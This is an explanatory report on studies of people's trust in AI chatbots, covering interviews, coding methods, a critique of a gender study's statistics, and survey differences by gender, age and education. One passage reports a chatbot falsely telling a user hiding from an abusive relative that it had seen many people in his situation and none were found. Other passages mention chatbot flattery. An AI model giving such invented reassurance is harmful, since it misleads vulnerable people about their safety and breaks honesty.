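Interviews can also reveal reasons that no questionnaire covers. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept a diary for two weeks, gave an interview and could share their chats. Seventeen of them felt safer confiding in AI than in people. One participant, April, said that AI "can't have thoughts or feelings or opinions of its own" and so couldn't judge anyone. April might well give the chatbot a low score for "kind" on the MDMT, which would count as low moral trust, yet April confided in it because April believed it had no mind. Another participant, Xiam, felt that some versions of the chatbot Claude had something like "moral character" and cared about people.

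People in the same interviews had several kinds of doubt. Thirteen worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, which is mostly a matter of performance trust. Eight thought that AI companies cared more about profit or winning a race than about people's interests, and six feared losing control of their personal data. Those are doubts about the companies' values. Twelve worried about flattery and what it might lead to, such as dependence and isolation, which is harder to classify. Owen suspected that a chatbot comforts people because its maker would lose customers if it kept contradicting them. If he is right, the comfort is a poor guide to his situation and also a way to keep him as a customer, so his worry is about both the chatbot's performance and the company's values.

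People also attach conditions to their trust. In the school interviews by Lai and colleagues, one participant used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Another said they needed references to look up before they could be confident in important information.

Interviews can still leave out a lot of what happened. In one of the 75 chats that Volpato and colleagues collected, Owen, who had cut off contact with an abusive relative, was afraid of being found. The chatbot replied that it had "seen many other people" in this situation and that none had been found or harassed, though it had no such experience. An interviewer who hadn't read the chat would not have known to ask Owen about that answer, and Owen might not have noticed anything wrong with it.

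### Turning answers into themes

Researchers analyse interviews by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages. Suppose the man on warfarin tells an interviewer, "It knows its drugs, but I'd like to know who pays for it." A researcher might label the first half "competence" and the second half "motives". After coding every transcript, she merges labels that mean nearly the same thing, groups related ones into themes such as "doubts about the company", and checks the themes against the transcripts.

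She can take her labels from theory or make them up as she reads. The coding instructions in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), an analysis of Reddit discussions, define three dimensions in advance: competence, benevolence and integrity. Ready-made labels make it easier to compare what people say with what questionnaires measure, but coders may overlook anything the labels don't cover. April's reason for confiding in a chatbot, for example, fits none of the three very well.

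Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, started from the answers instead. They surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Nine researchers independently labelled the written comments, producing 1,852 codes, which the team then grouped on a digital whiteboard. Volpato and colleagues combined the two approaches. They labelled the diaries without preset labels, used categories from an earlier review where the labels fitted, and went through five versions of the themes.

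Two people can label the same passage differently, so some research teams have two coders work separately and calculate how often they agree, a figure called inter-rater reliability. Landerberg and colleagues chose not to, because they regard coding as interpretation, with no single correct label for coders to agree on. Lai and colleagues had one person code all 68 interviews.

Using a single coder is reasonable if the aim is to collect the range of reasons people give. It is a bigger drawback if the aim is to learn which kind of trust people have in mind, because a single coder can't discover where two coders would disagree. If one coder files "it tells you what you want to hear" under accuracy and another files it under honesty, their disagreement is evidence that the two kinds of trust are hard to separate in ordinary speech.

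Counts of themes also need careful interpretation. Eight of the 24 people in the emotional support study raised the companies' motives, but the other 16 didn't necessarily trust the companies. Some may never have thought about those motives, and others may have thought them too obvious to mention.

### What ChatGPT wrote about men, women and non-binary people

A study of gender and trust in ChatGPT combined interviews with ratings on the dimensions of the MDMT, so readers can compare people's scores with their reasons. Between February and September 2024, the researchers interviewed 25 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Nine were non-binary or transgender, eight were women and eight were men. Most heard about the study through university emails, workplace chat groups or the social network X, so the sample was probably younger and better educated than the public.

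The interviews lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants rated their trust in ChatGPT, talked about mistakes and bias they had come across, and then read short texts it had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person". The characters did ordinary things such as buying a car or applying for a job. Each participant saw texts from four prompts, and for the last prompt the interviewer showed all four versions together for comparison. At the end, participants rated their trust again.

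The researchers generated the texts in February 2024 with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Several generations of models have replaced it since, so the reactions to these texts are weak evidence of how people would react to what ChatGPT writes now.

People in all three groups noticed that the characters differed by gender. Male characters came across as confident, and a man's car had an engine that "roared". Female characters were more hesitant and often discovering their independence, while non-binary characters mostly struggled with their identity. When the prompt said only "a person", ChatGPT often gave the character a gender anyway.

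The groups disagreed about how much this mattered. Several non-binary participants found the texts about non-binary people condescending, and one objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Women were critical too, and one said of the dramatic language, "They're just non-binary, not a mythical creature". Men also noticed the emphasis on identity, but two saw nothing wrong with the story and thought it realistic or even perfect. No man found the texts about women offensive, and some thought them very good. People were most likely to object to texts about people like them.

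The three groups disagreed much less about accuracy. People in all of them said that ChatGPT made most of its mistakes on technical or very specific questions, and that they could usually spot mistakes on subjects they knew. Judging by the interviews, the groups had similar experiences of ChatGPT's competence but different experiences of its fairness.

### How the groups rated their trust

Men gave ChatGPT the highest ratings for both performance trust and moral trust. Non-binary participants reported higher performance trust than women but about the same moral trust. Across all 25 participants, performance trust was higher than moral trust, and both were lower after the interview than before.

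The interviews help explain the moral ratings, since many of the non-binary participants and women objected to how ChatGPT portrayed people like them. But the interviews don't explain why non-binary participants trusted its performance more than women did, since the groups described its accuracy similarly.

Participants also considered two situations in which relying on ChatGPT could do harm. In the first, they were ill and their doctor was unsure of the diagnosis. Seventeen of the 25 were reluctant to recommend ChatGPT to help the doctor. Some pointed out that it couldn't examine a patient or see a rash, and one feared that its answers were so convincing that doctors might accept them without question. Two said they might trust it more if its developers trained it specifically on medical data. Newer chatbots can look at photographs, which partly answers the objection about rashes.

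In the second situation, participants were on a game show where they could win or lose money on general-knowledge questions and use only one source of help. Thirteen preferred a search engine, books or an online community, mainly because they could check where the information came from. Six chose ChatGPT, mostly for its speed.

These answers are about reliance, and nearly all the reasons people gave concern performance. Someone could believe that ChatGPT is honest and still not want it to diagnose a rash it can't see. The 17 who were reluctant therefore tell us little about moral trust.

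The researchers also compared people by their experience with AI tools and their knowledge of bias in LLMs. People with more experience trusted ChatGPT more on both measures, and people who knew more about bias trusted it less on both. Trust fell most during the interview among people with a medium level of knowledge about bias. The researchers suggest that these participants knew enough to recognise bias but not enough to put it in context. They may be right, but the groups were small, with twelve people who had medium knowledge, nine who had high knowledge and four who had low knowledge.

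The general fall in trust is also hard to interpret. Participants had just spent an hour recalling ChatGPT's mistakes and reading stereotyped texts, so they may have changed their minds for good reason. They may also have guessed what the interviewer was interested in and given lower ratings to be helpful, a possibility the researchers raise. A comparison group that spent the hour discussing something else would have helped separate the effect of the texts from the effect of rating ChatGPT twice.

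### Whether 25 people can support these results

The researchers report their results as chi-square values, which grow with the evidence that a difference is more than chance.

| Comparison | Chi-square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 70.55 | Men's trust highest |
| Experience with AI | 26.68 | More experience, more trust |
| Knowledge of bias | 21.82 | More knowledge, less trust |
| Kind of trust | 20.40 | Performance trust above moral trust |
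| Before and after | 15.80 | Lower after the interview |
| Change over time by knowledge of bias | 7.76 | Largest fall with medium knowledge |

The researchers report a *p*-value below 0.001 for each of these, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 studies.

The value for gender is suspiciously high for such a small study. A comparison of three groups has two degrees of freedom, because two differences are enough to describe how three averages are spread out. If each participant counted once, 22 degrees of freedom would remain for differences between people of the same gender (25 people minus three group averages). Gender's share of the variation in trust would then be about

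70.55 ÷ (70.55 + 22) = 0.76.

Gender would account for three quarters of the differences in how much people trusted ChatGPT, leaving one quarter for experience, temperament, occupation and everything else. Sex accounts for only about half of the variation even in adult height.

More likely, the analysis treated many ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. The researchers say their model included gender, the kind of trust and the time of the rating, but they don't mention adjusting for which person gave each rating. If everyone rated all 20 words of the current MDMT twice, there would be 1,000 ratings, and gender would account for 7% of the variation, which is much more believable.

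But 1,000 ratings from 25 people are much weaker evidence about gender than ratings from 1,000 people. A man who is generous on one word tends to be generous on the next, so his 40 ratings mostly repeat the same information. To correct for this, statisticians can divide the chi-square by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *r* is the correlation between ratings by the same person. With 40 ratings and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 12.7. The chi-square for gender falls from 70.55 to about 5.6 and the *p*-value rises to about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the correlation were only 0.1, the difference would still be clear. Since whole subscales of the MDMT often correlate above 0.5, the higher figure is at least as plausible.

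The last row of the table has a different problem. A chi-square of 7.76 gives a *p*-value of about 0.005 with one degree of freedom and about 0.02 with two, so the *p*-value can't be below 0.001. This may be a misprint, or 7.76 may be an *F* value, a related statistic. In that case the *p*-value could be correct, but only if the analysis had more than about 60 independent ratings, which would again mean counting several ratings per person as independent.

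All of this is inference from the published figures. The researchers could settle it by averaging each person's ratings and rerunning the comparison. Until someone does, the gender difference is best taken as a pattern among these 25 people. With only eight men, one man giving 7s instead of 3s would raise the men's average by half a point. The researchers also tested gender, experience and knowledge of bias in separate models. If the men had more experience with AI, the gender and experience results could partly reflect the same difference.

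The evidence is stronger for the higher ratings of performance than of morality, and for the fall in trust. Both findings compare ratings from the same people, so a generous rater raises both sides of the comparison.

### Regular users and people who stay away

The high performance trust of the non-binary participants seems to conflict with the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, in which the 21 transgender respondents felt much less positive about chatbots than the other respondents did. LGBTQ+ respondents as a whole were also less likely to have used a chatbot for advice, by an average of 8.5 percentage points across 15 situations, although the range of uncertainty just included no difference.

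The two findings can both be true. The ChatGPT interviews included only people who already used it weekly, which excluded non-binary people who avoid chatbots. The survey by Hobbs and colleagues included people who had decided against using chatbots. Feeling positive about chatbots also involves more than performance trust, since someone can think a chatbot is competent but dislike what it does to people who depend on it. Several LGBTQ+ respondents said they were cautious because of chatbots' flattery and effects on their own thinking.

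Others had a reason for moral trust in chatbots, which they felt might be less biased against LGBTQ+ people than people they knew offline were. An average trust score would not show this reason. They were comparing the chatbot with a hostile family or town, so they could also find ChatGPT's stories condescending.

### What happens to trust over a longer time

The fall in trust during a single interview may not last. Landerberg and colleagues followed users of My AI for a month and found that their views of it didn't all change in the same way. Some found it more natural to talk to and discovered new uses for it, while others became more critical as they noticed errors, adverts or how little they knew about what happened to their data. Several said they would stop using it after the study because they didn't trust it.

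People who had used chatbots for longer described changing what they used them for. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) is based on hour-long interviews in 2025 about sustained use of language models. The interviewer asked about specific times when people's trust had grown or declined, which is harder to answer with a general opinion than "How much do you trust it?" Some people had lost trust and abandoned the tools when using them became too much trouble. Others kept changing which tasks they would hand over.

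Among the regular users in the emotional support study, trust grew partly with practice. Seventeen of the 24 described learning to shape the chatbot's answers through instructions and feedback, and one trusted it more because they had told it how to respond. This may be a poor reason for trust, because users can teach a chatbot to be agreeable as well as brief or gentle, and an agreeable chatbot will probably give them worse advice that they like more.

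### A survey of students in Edinburgh

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of whom studied computer science, and interviewed four of them to help interpret the results. The students gave one overall rating of their trust in ChatGPT, from 1 to 5, and also rated it on seven aspects, such as expertise, ease of use and reputation.

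Expertise predicted overall trust best. Students who rated it one point higher tended to rate their trust 0.34 points higher, if their other ratings were the same. The only other aspect with a statistically significant effect was one that Bouyzourn and Birch call "risk". The name is confusing, because a high score means the student thinks ChatGPT complies with ethical standards. A one-point higher score on this aspect went with 0.19 points more trust. So students' overall trust seems to have depended on both performance trust and moral trust, but more on performance trust.

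Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than those who used it less often (averages of 3.43 and 2.85). Students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted it less than those who didn't or weren't sure (3.06 and 3.35). The second difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.049), so it could easily disappear in another sample.

The result for understanding seems consistent with the study of 25 ChatGPT users, even though people with more AI expertise trusted it more in that study. "Expertise" there meant experience with AI tools, which is closer to how often the Edinburgh students used ChatGPT. Knowing about bias is closer to understanding how the models work. Read this way, both studies found higher trust among people with more practice and lower trust among people who knew more about what can go wrong. Neither study shows what causes what, since people who trust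 a chatbot have more reason to keep using it.

The interviews were most useful for interpreting one survey result. In the survey, how human-like students found ChatGPT had no clear relation to how much they trusted it (the correlation was 0.135, which could be due to chance). But the interviewed students had strong feelings about it. Tom sometimes liked the conversational tone. Fernanda found it "absolutely terrifying", and Ella said that its attempts to seem human made her distrust it: "I feel like I'm being tricked." Ella's reason is plainly about honesty, which researchers could not have learned from the correlation. If a human manner reassures some people and alarms others, the two effects can cancel out and leave a correlation near zero. Four interviews are enough to suggest this explanation but not to show that it holds for the other 111 students.

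Bouyzourn and Birch are less convincing about references. Of eleven tasks, students trusted ChatGPT least to find sources, with an average of 2.19 out of 5, which suggests that most were wary. Ishaan, a postgraduate, trusted it to gather information at first but stopped when he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. Trust in its sources was also the task rating most closely related to overall trust, with a correlation of 0.312. This shows only that students who were less wary about sources also tended to trust ChatGPT more in general, but Bouyzourn and Birch take it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

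Tom trusted it to find errors in his code for a simpler reason: "either it gets it right or I still have the bug." He could check the result at once and would be no worse off if it failed, so he hardly needed to trust it. A survey would still have counted his answer as trust.

Bouyzourn and Birch don't report whether men and women in their survey differed in trust, so their results neither support nor weaken the finding that men trust ChatGPT more.

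## Gender differences in larger surveys

In the study of 25 ChatGPT users, men gave the highest ratings for both performance trust and moral trust. Larger surveys could test whether this holds more widely, but most measure something else. Some measure whether people use chatbots, some whether they trust the answers, and many whether they think AI will be good or bad for society. These attitudes can differ within one person. For example, a woman could use a chatbot every day and trust its answers about tax, but doubt that its maker cares about her and expect her daughter to lose a job to AI.

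The gap between men and women depends on what a survey measures. Men and women differ little in whether they use chatbots at all and, in the best British data, hardly at all in how much they trust the answers. They differ much more in how they expect AI to affect society. Large surveys provide very little evidence about trust in a chatbot's intentions.

### Who uses chatbots, and how much

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 found that 50% of men and 47% of women ever use chatbots (*The gender gap in AI*, 2026). Two years earlier the figures were 39% and 28%, although Pew then asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. Park's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026) republished the analysis in October, so the two publications are one piece of evidence.

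Men still use chatbots more often than women. In the Pew survey, 27% of men and 20% of women used them daily. The same share of men and women (44%) used ChatGPT, but more men used Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Claude.

Some of the gender difference in reported AI use may come from how people describe their own use. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), a report from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, compares a survey of more than 5,000 US adults with separate desktop browsing records from the National Internet Observatory. In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference between men and women in whether they had ever used it.

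Men may overstate their familiarity with AI. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that 53% of men in the same Harvard survey said they recognised two senior figures in AI who did not exist. Men and women differed much less in factual knowledge than in confidence. If some men also exaggerate how much they use AI, surveys will overstate the gap in use. Desktop records do show one clear difference, although they miss anything people do on their phones. Among people who used AI, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women spent 2.9%.

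The gender gap in AI use may be harder to close in some places. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* describes research with more than 17,000 adults in Kenya, in which women were 13.1% less likely than men to adopt ChatGPT even when researchers offered help getting access.

### Trust in a chatbot's answers

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on trust in answers, from an online survey of 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Participants rated how far they trusted information from six sources: chatbots, experts, friends and family, online search, newspapers and television, and social media. Each participant did this for two topics, picked at random from a list of six. The ratings are mainly about accuracy, so they measure performance trust.

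On every topic, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media. They trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change, where they trusted chatbots more than friends and family.

Enock and Margetts then tested which people were more likely to trust chatbots at least "somewhat", and they report the results as odds ratios. The odds are the chance that someone trusts chatbots divided by the chance that they don't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The odds ratio is men's odds divided by everyone else's, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are equal and a ratio above 1 means men are more likely to trust chatbots. The brackets in the table give the range of uncertainty.

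| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Odds ratio for men | Odds ratio for each extra ten years of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 1.49 (1.03 to 2.15) | 1.10 |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 0.70 (0.49 to 1.01) | 1.08 |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 1.20 (0.83 to 1.73) | 1.13 |
| Health | 66.9% | 1.28 (0.90 to 1.81) | 1.14 |
| Elections | 63.0% | 0.93 (0.66 to 1.31) | 1.12 |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 0.98 (0.70 to 1.37) | 0.91 |

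Men were clearly more trusting on only one topic, public services, where the ratio corresponds to roughly 75% of men and 67% of everyone else. On climate change, men were less trusting by about as much, but the gap narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. With six topics, there is about a one in four chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference when none exists. Averaging the six results gives a ratio of about 1.07, with a range of roughly 0.9 to 1.25, which is a gap of one or two percentage points and could easily be zero.

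These comparisons are between men and women who are alike in whether they use chatbots regularly, meaning at least weekly. Regular users were far more likely to trust the answers, with odds between 3.27 and 4.54 times those of other people. On an average topic, their chance of trusting the answers was roughly 72%, compared with 41% for other people. If more men than women are regular users, the raw gender gap in trust will be somewhat larger than the gap in the table. For example, if regular use were seven percentage points more common among men, as daily use is in the United States, the raw gap would be about two points larger.

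The sample is a bigger limitation. Nearly 93% of participants had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in another British survey from 2026, because people who join online research panels tend to be comfortable with technology. If women who distrust chatbots stay off such panels, this survey will have missed part of the gender gap in trust.

Age was more clearly related to trust than gender was. Older people were more likely to trust chatbots on elections, legal matters and health. The ratio for health was 1.14 per decade, so if 60% of 30-year-olds trusted the answers, about 72% of 70-year-olds with similar habits would. People further to the political right were also slightly more trusting on elections, legal matters and personal relationships. Having a degree made no clear difference on any topic.

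How people used chatbots followed a different pattern. Among weekly users, older people were less likely to use them for any of the survey's five purposes, which ranged from practical tasks to role-play. Graduates were more likely to use them for practical tasks and planning. Men were more likely than women to use them for role-play, and perhaps for practical tasks, but there was no clear gender difference in planning or "deep and meaningful" conversation.

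### Closeness and reliance

A US study, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, found a larger gender gap using a questionnaire called the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI). Between May and August 2024, it surveyed 1,000 people, 521 of whom had used an LLM. The questionnaire has a "closeness" scale and a "reliance" scale, each with three statements that people rate from 1 to 5. Men and younger people scored higher on both scales.

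The table gives the regression coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A negative coefficient means that women, or older people, scored lower.

| | Closeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.317 (0.135) | −0.638 (0.272) |
| Older people compared with younger | −0.457 (0.147) | −0.284 (0.092) |

If each scale is the sum of a person's three ratings, it runs from 3 to 15, and the published figures for the individual statements imply a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for both scales. Dividing the gender coefficients by 3.3 gives gaps of 0.10 standard deviations for closeness and 0.19 for reliance.

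These figures may be wrong, because the paper doesn't give the units of its coefficients, and the units can't all be the same. For example, the age coefficient for closeness can't be in points per year, since someone 20 years older would then score 9 points lower on a scale with a range of 12. The standard errors are also inconsistent. In two regressions on the same people with the same predictors, the ratio of the standard error for gender to the standard error for age should be the same, but it is 0.9 for closeness and 3 for reliance.

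A way round this is to divide each coefficient by its own standard error, which cancels the units. For gender the result is about 2.35 on both scales. With 291 men and 230 women, the gap in standard deviations is then

2.35 × √(1/291 + 1/230) = 0.21.

So the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation on both scales. If we picked a man and a woman at random from these users, the man would have the higher score about 56% of the time. Gender accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores and age for about 2%. (The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.005 for gender and closeness, but a ratio of 2.35 corresponds to about 0.02.)

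Neither scale measures only one kind of trust. Although its name suggests moral trust, Closeness has only one statement about good intentions, which is that LLMs would respond "constructively and caringly" to concerns about wellbeing. The others are about feeling dismay at losing access to an LLM and investing a lot of time in prompts. Reliance includes a statement about careless work, which concerns performance, and another that "the last word is always mine". Agreeing with the second statement raises the Reliance score, even though it describes someone who keeps checking.

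The statement about spending time on prompts may help explain why this study found a gender gap in trust of 0.21, when the British results are equivalent to about 0.04. People who use chatbots more will tend to agree with that statement, so a gap in use can appear as a gap in trust. The study also did not distinguish people who had used an LLM once from frequent users. By the paper's counts, about 60% of the men and 44% of the women in its 2024 sample had used an LLM.

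### Trust in intentions

Some surveys find that women trust AI less than men do, but they do not show whether the difference is in performance trust, moral trust, or both. The Shorenstein Center reports low trust among both men and women, and lower trust among women. Carnegie California (2025) also found lower trust among women in its survey of the state.

Men and women in the Harvard survey both said that AI development and AI-generated content represent men's needs and perspectives better, which gives women a reason to doubt AI's fairness. Fairness belongs to the ethical part of moral trust, and many of the women and non-binary people in the ChatGPT interviews objected to unfair portrayal. But someone can notice that a product suits men better and still think its makers mean well.

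*Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (Peck, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,000 US consumers by the bank Morgan Stanley. Among people with a negative view of AI, 49% of men and 39% of women gave data privacy as a reason, while roughly equal shares mentioned scams and misinformation. The higher privacy figure for men doesn't necessarily mean that men are more suspicious of AI companies' motives, because the percentages leave out everyone who had a positive view, and more of those were men. If, for example, 25% of men and 40% of women were negative about AI, then about 12% of all men and 16% of all women would have a negative view partly because of privacy, which would reverse the gap.

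Women are also more likely than men to confide in chatbots. Pew found that 11% of women and 8% of men used them for emotional support or advice. Among the weekly users in the survey by Enock and Margetts, the figures were roughly 35% and 27%. This doesn't necessarily mean that women have more moral trust in chatbots. In the interviews about emotional support, April confided in a chatbot because it couldn't judge anyone.

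### Expectations about AI's effects

The gender gaps are widest on questions about how AI will affect people's lives. The table shows the Pew Research Center survey's results for questions about the next 20 years and the pace of AI development.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect them personally for the better | 29% | 17% |
| AI will affect them personally for the worse | 27% | 33% |
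| AI will affect society for the better | 22% | 11% |
| AI will affect society for the worse | 36% | 43% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |

Men were about equally likely to expect AI to benefit or harm them, while women expected harm about twice as often as benefit. Women were also more often unsure how AI would affect their own lives (22%, compared with 16% of men), so their lower optimism partly reflects uncertainty.

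The Morgan Stanley poll found an even wider difference with a vaguer question. Peck reports that positive views of AI outnumbered negative ones by 30 points among men, while negative views led by one point among women. In April 2026, positive views had led by six points among women, and men's views had hardly changed since then. Some of women's objections were to data centres rather than to what AI systems do. Among people with negative views, 44% of women and 36% of men didn't want a data centre near their home.

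In the British survey, the same people answered questions about trust and about AI's effects. Women trusted chatbots' answers about as much as men did but were more pessimistic about chatbots. On a scale from 0 (chatbots will do more harm than good) to 100 (more good than harm), men scored 7.35 points higher than other people, after Enock and Margetts allowed for regular use, age, education and politics. That is about 0.3 standard deviations, many times the gap in trust in answers. Men were also less likely to worry about the risks, by a margin equivalent to about 66% for men against 73% for others.

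The other group differences were smaller, except that regular users scored almost 19 points higher. Older people and people further to the political right were slightly more positive and less worried. Education again made no clear difference.

People can worry about AI without distrusting any chatbot. A customer service worker may fear for her job because she thinks chatbots are good at it. Counting her survey answer as distrust gets her view of their competence backwards.

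### Why reviews find no consistent gender gap

Reviews that combine many studies show a less consistent pattern. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues' *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) pooled 65 articles to find out which features of people, AI systems and situations predict trust. Dang and Li (2025) reviewed more than 500 studies from 62 countries. Everett and colleagues, who cite both, describe the evidence on gender as inconsistent or even null.

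They suggest that this is because people trust different systems differently. In one study they cite, women trusted an autonomous "robo-cop" more than men did, while in another, men were more trusting of robots that assist older adults. The TILLMI paper also cites a study of teachers in six countries that found no gender difference in trust in AI for education. If men trust chatbots slightly more and women trust security robots slightly more, a review that averages the two will find no overall difference, even though both differences are real. Only about a third of the studies that Dang and Li reviewed were about chatbots.

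Many studies are also too small to detect the gap that larger surveys suggest. *Trusting the Machine* found no significant gender difference in the general tendency to trust AI among 114 students. If half of them were women, a study of that size would detect a gap of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 390 men and 390 women. Small studies will therefore produce many null results and a few significant ones that exaggerate the gap, because only large observed gaps reach significance in small samples.

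But the reviews and the surveys disagree less than they seem to. The reviews are about trust, and the survey with the most careful questions about trust in chatbots' answers also found almost no gender gap. The large, consistent differences are in views of AI's effects on society, which the reviews weren't designed to measure.

### Non-binary and transgender people

Ordinary national surveys include too few non-binary people to support conclusions about them. Enock and Margetts had four among the 2,002 participants in their British survey, and their models compare men with everyone else, so any effect of being non-binary can't be separated from the results for women. The TILLMI study reports that 0.01% of its 1,000 participants were non-binary, which must be a misprint for 0.1%, or one person. Pew's analysis covers only men and women. At the rate in the British survey, researchers would have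 to question almost 200,000 people to reach 390 who were non-binary.

The practical solution is to recruit more people from small groups than a random sample would contain. Haimson and colleagues did this in a 2025 US survey of attitudes to AI and found that non-binary and transgender people viewed AI more negatively than other participants did. This fits what Hobbs and colleagues found among their transgender respondents.

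The survey's results are also consistent with one finding of the ChatGPT interview study, that non-binary participants gave lower moral ratings than men did. But the survey measured general attitudes, so it can't test the study's other finding, that non-binary participants trusted ChatGPT's performance more than women did.

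## Differences by age, education, experience, ethnicity and country

Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group in the United States and are also the most likely to expect AI to do harm. As with gender, a group can look very different in a survey about AI's effects than in one about trust in a chatbot's answers.

### Age

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) uses the same Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in which men were more optimistic about AI than women. It compares how age groups use AI and what effects they expect it to have over the next 20 years, but does not compare their trust in it.

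| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| AI will affect society for the worse | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| AI will affect society for the better | 14% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| AI will affect them personally for the worse | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| AI will affect them personally for the better | 20% | 26% | 24% | 17% |
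| Not sure how AI will affect them personally | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% |

Differences in how many people weren't sure, shown in the last row, account for much of the age gap in personal pessimism. If we leave those people out, about 42% of the youngest group and 39% of the oldest expect AI to harm them, so the gap shrinks from nine points to about three. The gap in views about society shrinks less, from 13 points to about eight. Young people don't stand out on every question. When Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether AI made them more concerned or more excited, about half or more in every age group were more concerned.

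Older people who use chatbots don't seem especially wary of them. Among all adults, 27% of the youngest group and 11% of the oldest use chatbots for medical advice. Dividing by the share of each group that uses chatbots at all gives about 41% of young users and 48% of older ones. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that older users avoid medical questions, where a wrong answer could hurt them. Young users are more likely to think chatbots hurt their creativity (about 30%, compared with about 9% of users aged 65 and over).

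The largest survey of trust itself is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. Each person was asked about one of four subjects, assigned at random: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The main question was how willing they were to trust it, which doesn't separate performance trust from moral trust. Of people aged 18 to 34, 51% were willing, compared with 48% of those aged 35 to 54 and 38% of those aged 55 and over.

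In the British survey by Enock and Margetts, older people were slightly more likely than younger people to trust chatbots' answers on most topics. The two results can both be right, because the British comparison controls for whether people use chatbots regularly. In the international survey, over 80% of people under 35 used AI tools at least every few months, compared with fewer than 50% of those aged 55 and over.

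Suppose that 72% of regular users trust a chatbot's answers and 41% of other people do, as on an average topic in Britain. If 80% of young people and 50% of old people were regular users, trust would be about nine points higher among the young, even if age itself had no effect on trust. Those nine points would be most of the 13-point gap in the international survey, although the two surveys define regular use differently and ask about different kinds of trust.

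Differences in use may not fully explain why trust varies with age. Younger people also scored higher on both TILLMI scales in an analysis limited to people who had used an LLM, though some had used one much more than others. Everett and colleagues describe the wider research on age as inconsistent.

### Education, income and experience

Trust in AI differs more by income and training than by age. The table shows who was willing to trust AI in the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG.

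| Group | Willing to trust AI |
|---|---|
| High income | 69% |
| Middle income | 45% |
| Low income | 32% |
| Some AI training or education | 60% |
| No AI training or education | 37% |
| University education | 52% |
| No university education | 39% |

The same survey found no difference between men and women on any of its main measures.

The table combines 47 countries, so some of these gaps could come from where people live. People in emerging economies (17 of the 47 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil) trust AI more and are also more likely to report AI training. If training made no difference within the emerging economies or within the other countries, trust would still be higher among trained people in the combined figures, but only by about three points. The actual gap is 23 points, so the difference between the two groups of countries can't explain most of it.

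The groups in the table also overlap. Seventy per cent of high earners had some AI training, compared with 18% of low earners, so training may explain part of the difference by income, or income may explain part of the difference by training. A manager whose employer pays for an AI course is probably well paid already, and may have asked for the course because she liked the tools.

Education seems to matter less when people are asked about chatbots and the analysis controls for use. In the British survey, which did both, having a degree made no clear difference to trust. Graduates in the international survey may trust AI more partly because more of them use it.

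People with more experience of AI tend to trust it more. Across the 47 countries, the correlation between trust and how often people used AI was 0.48. But as use spread, average trust fell. The University of Melbourne and KPMG had asked some of the same questions in 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Between then and the later survey, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The share of people who saw AI systems as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share willing to rely on their output fell from 52% to 43%.

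Users can be more trusting than non-users even while average trust falls. The first people to take up a technology are usually the keenest, and those who follow may use it because their employer expects them to. People may have learned from experience that AI invents facts and has other faults, as the researchers suggest. The question may also have changed meaning, since many people who read "AI" in 2022 would have thought of film recommendations or voice assistants, and two years later they would have thought of ChatGPT. The surveys sampled different people each time, so they can't show whether any individual lost trust.

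### What people know about AI

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, all 36 chose customers who knew more about AI.

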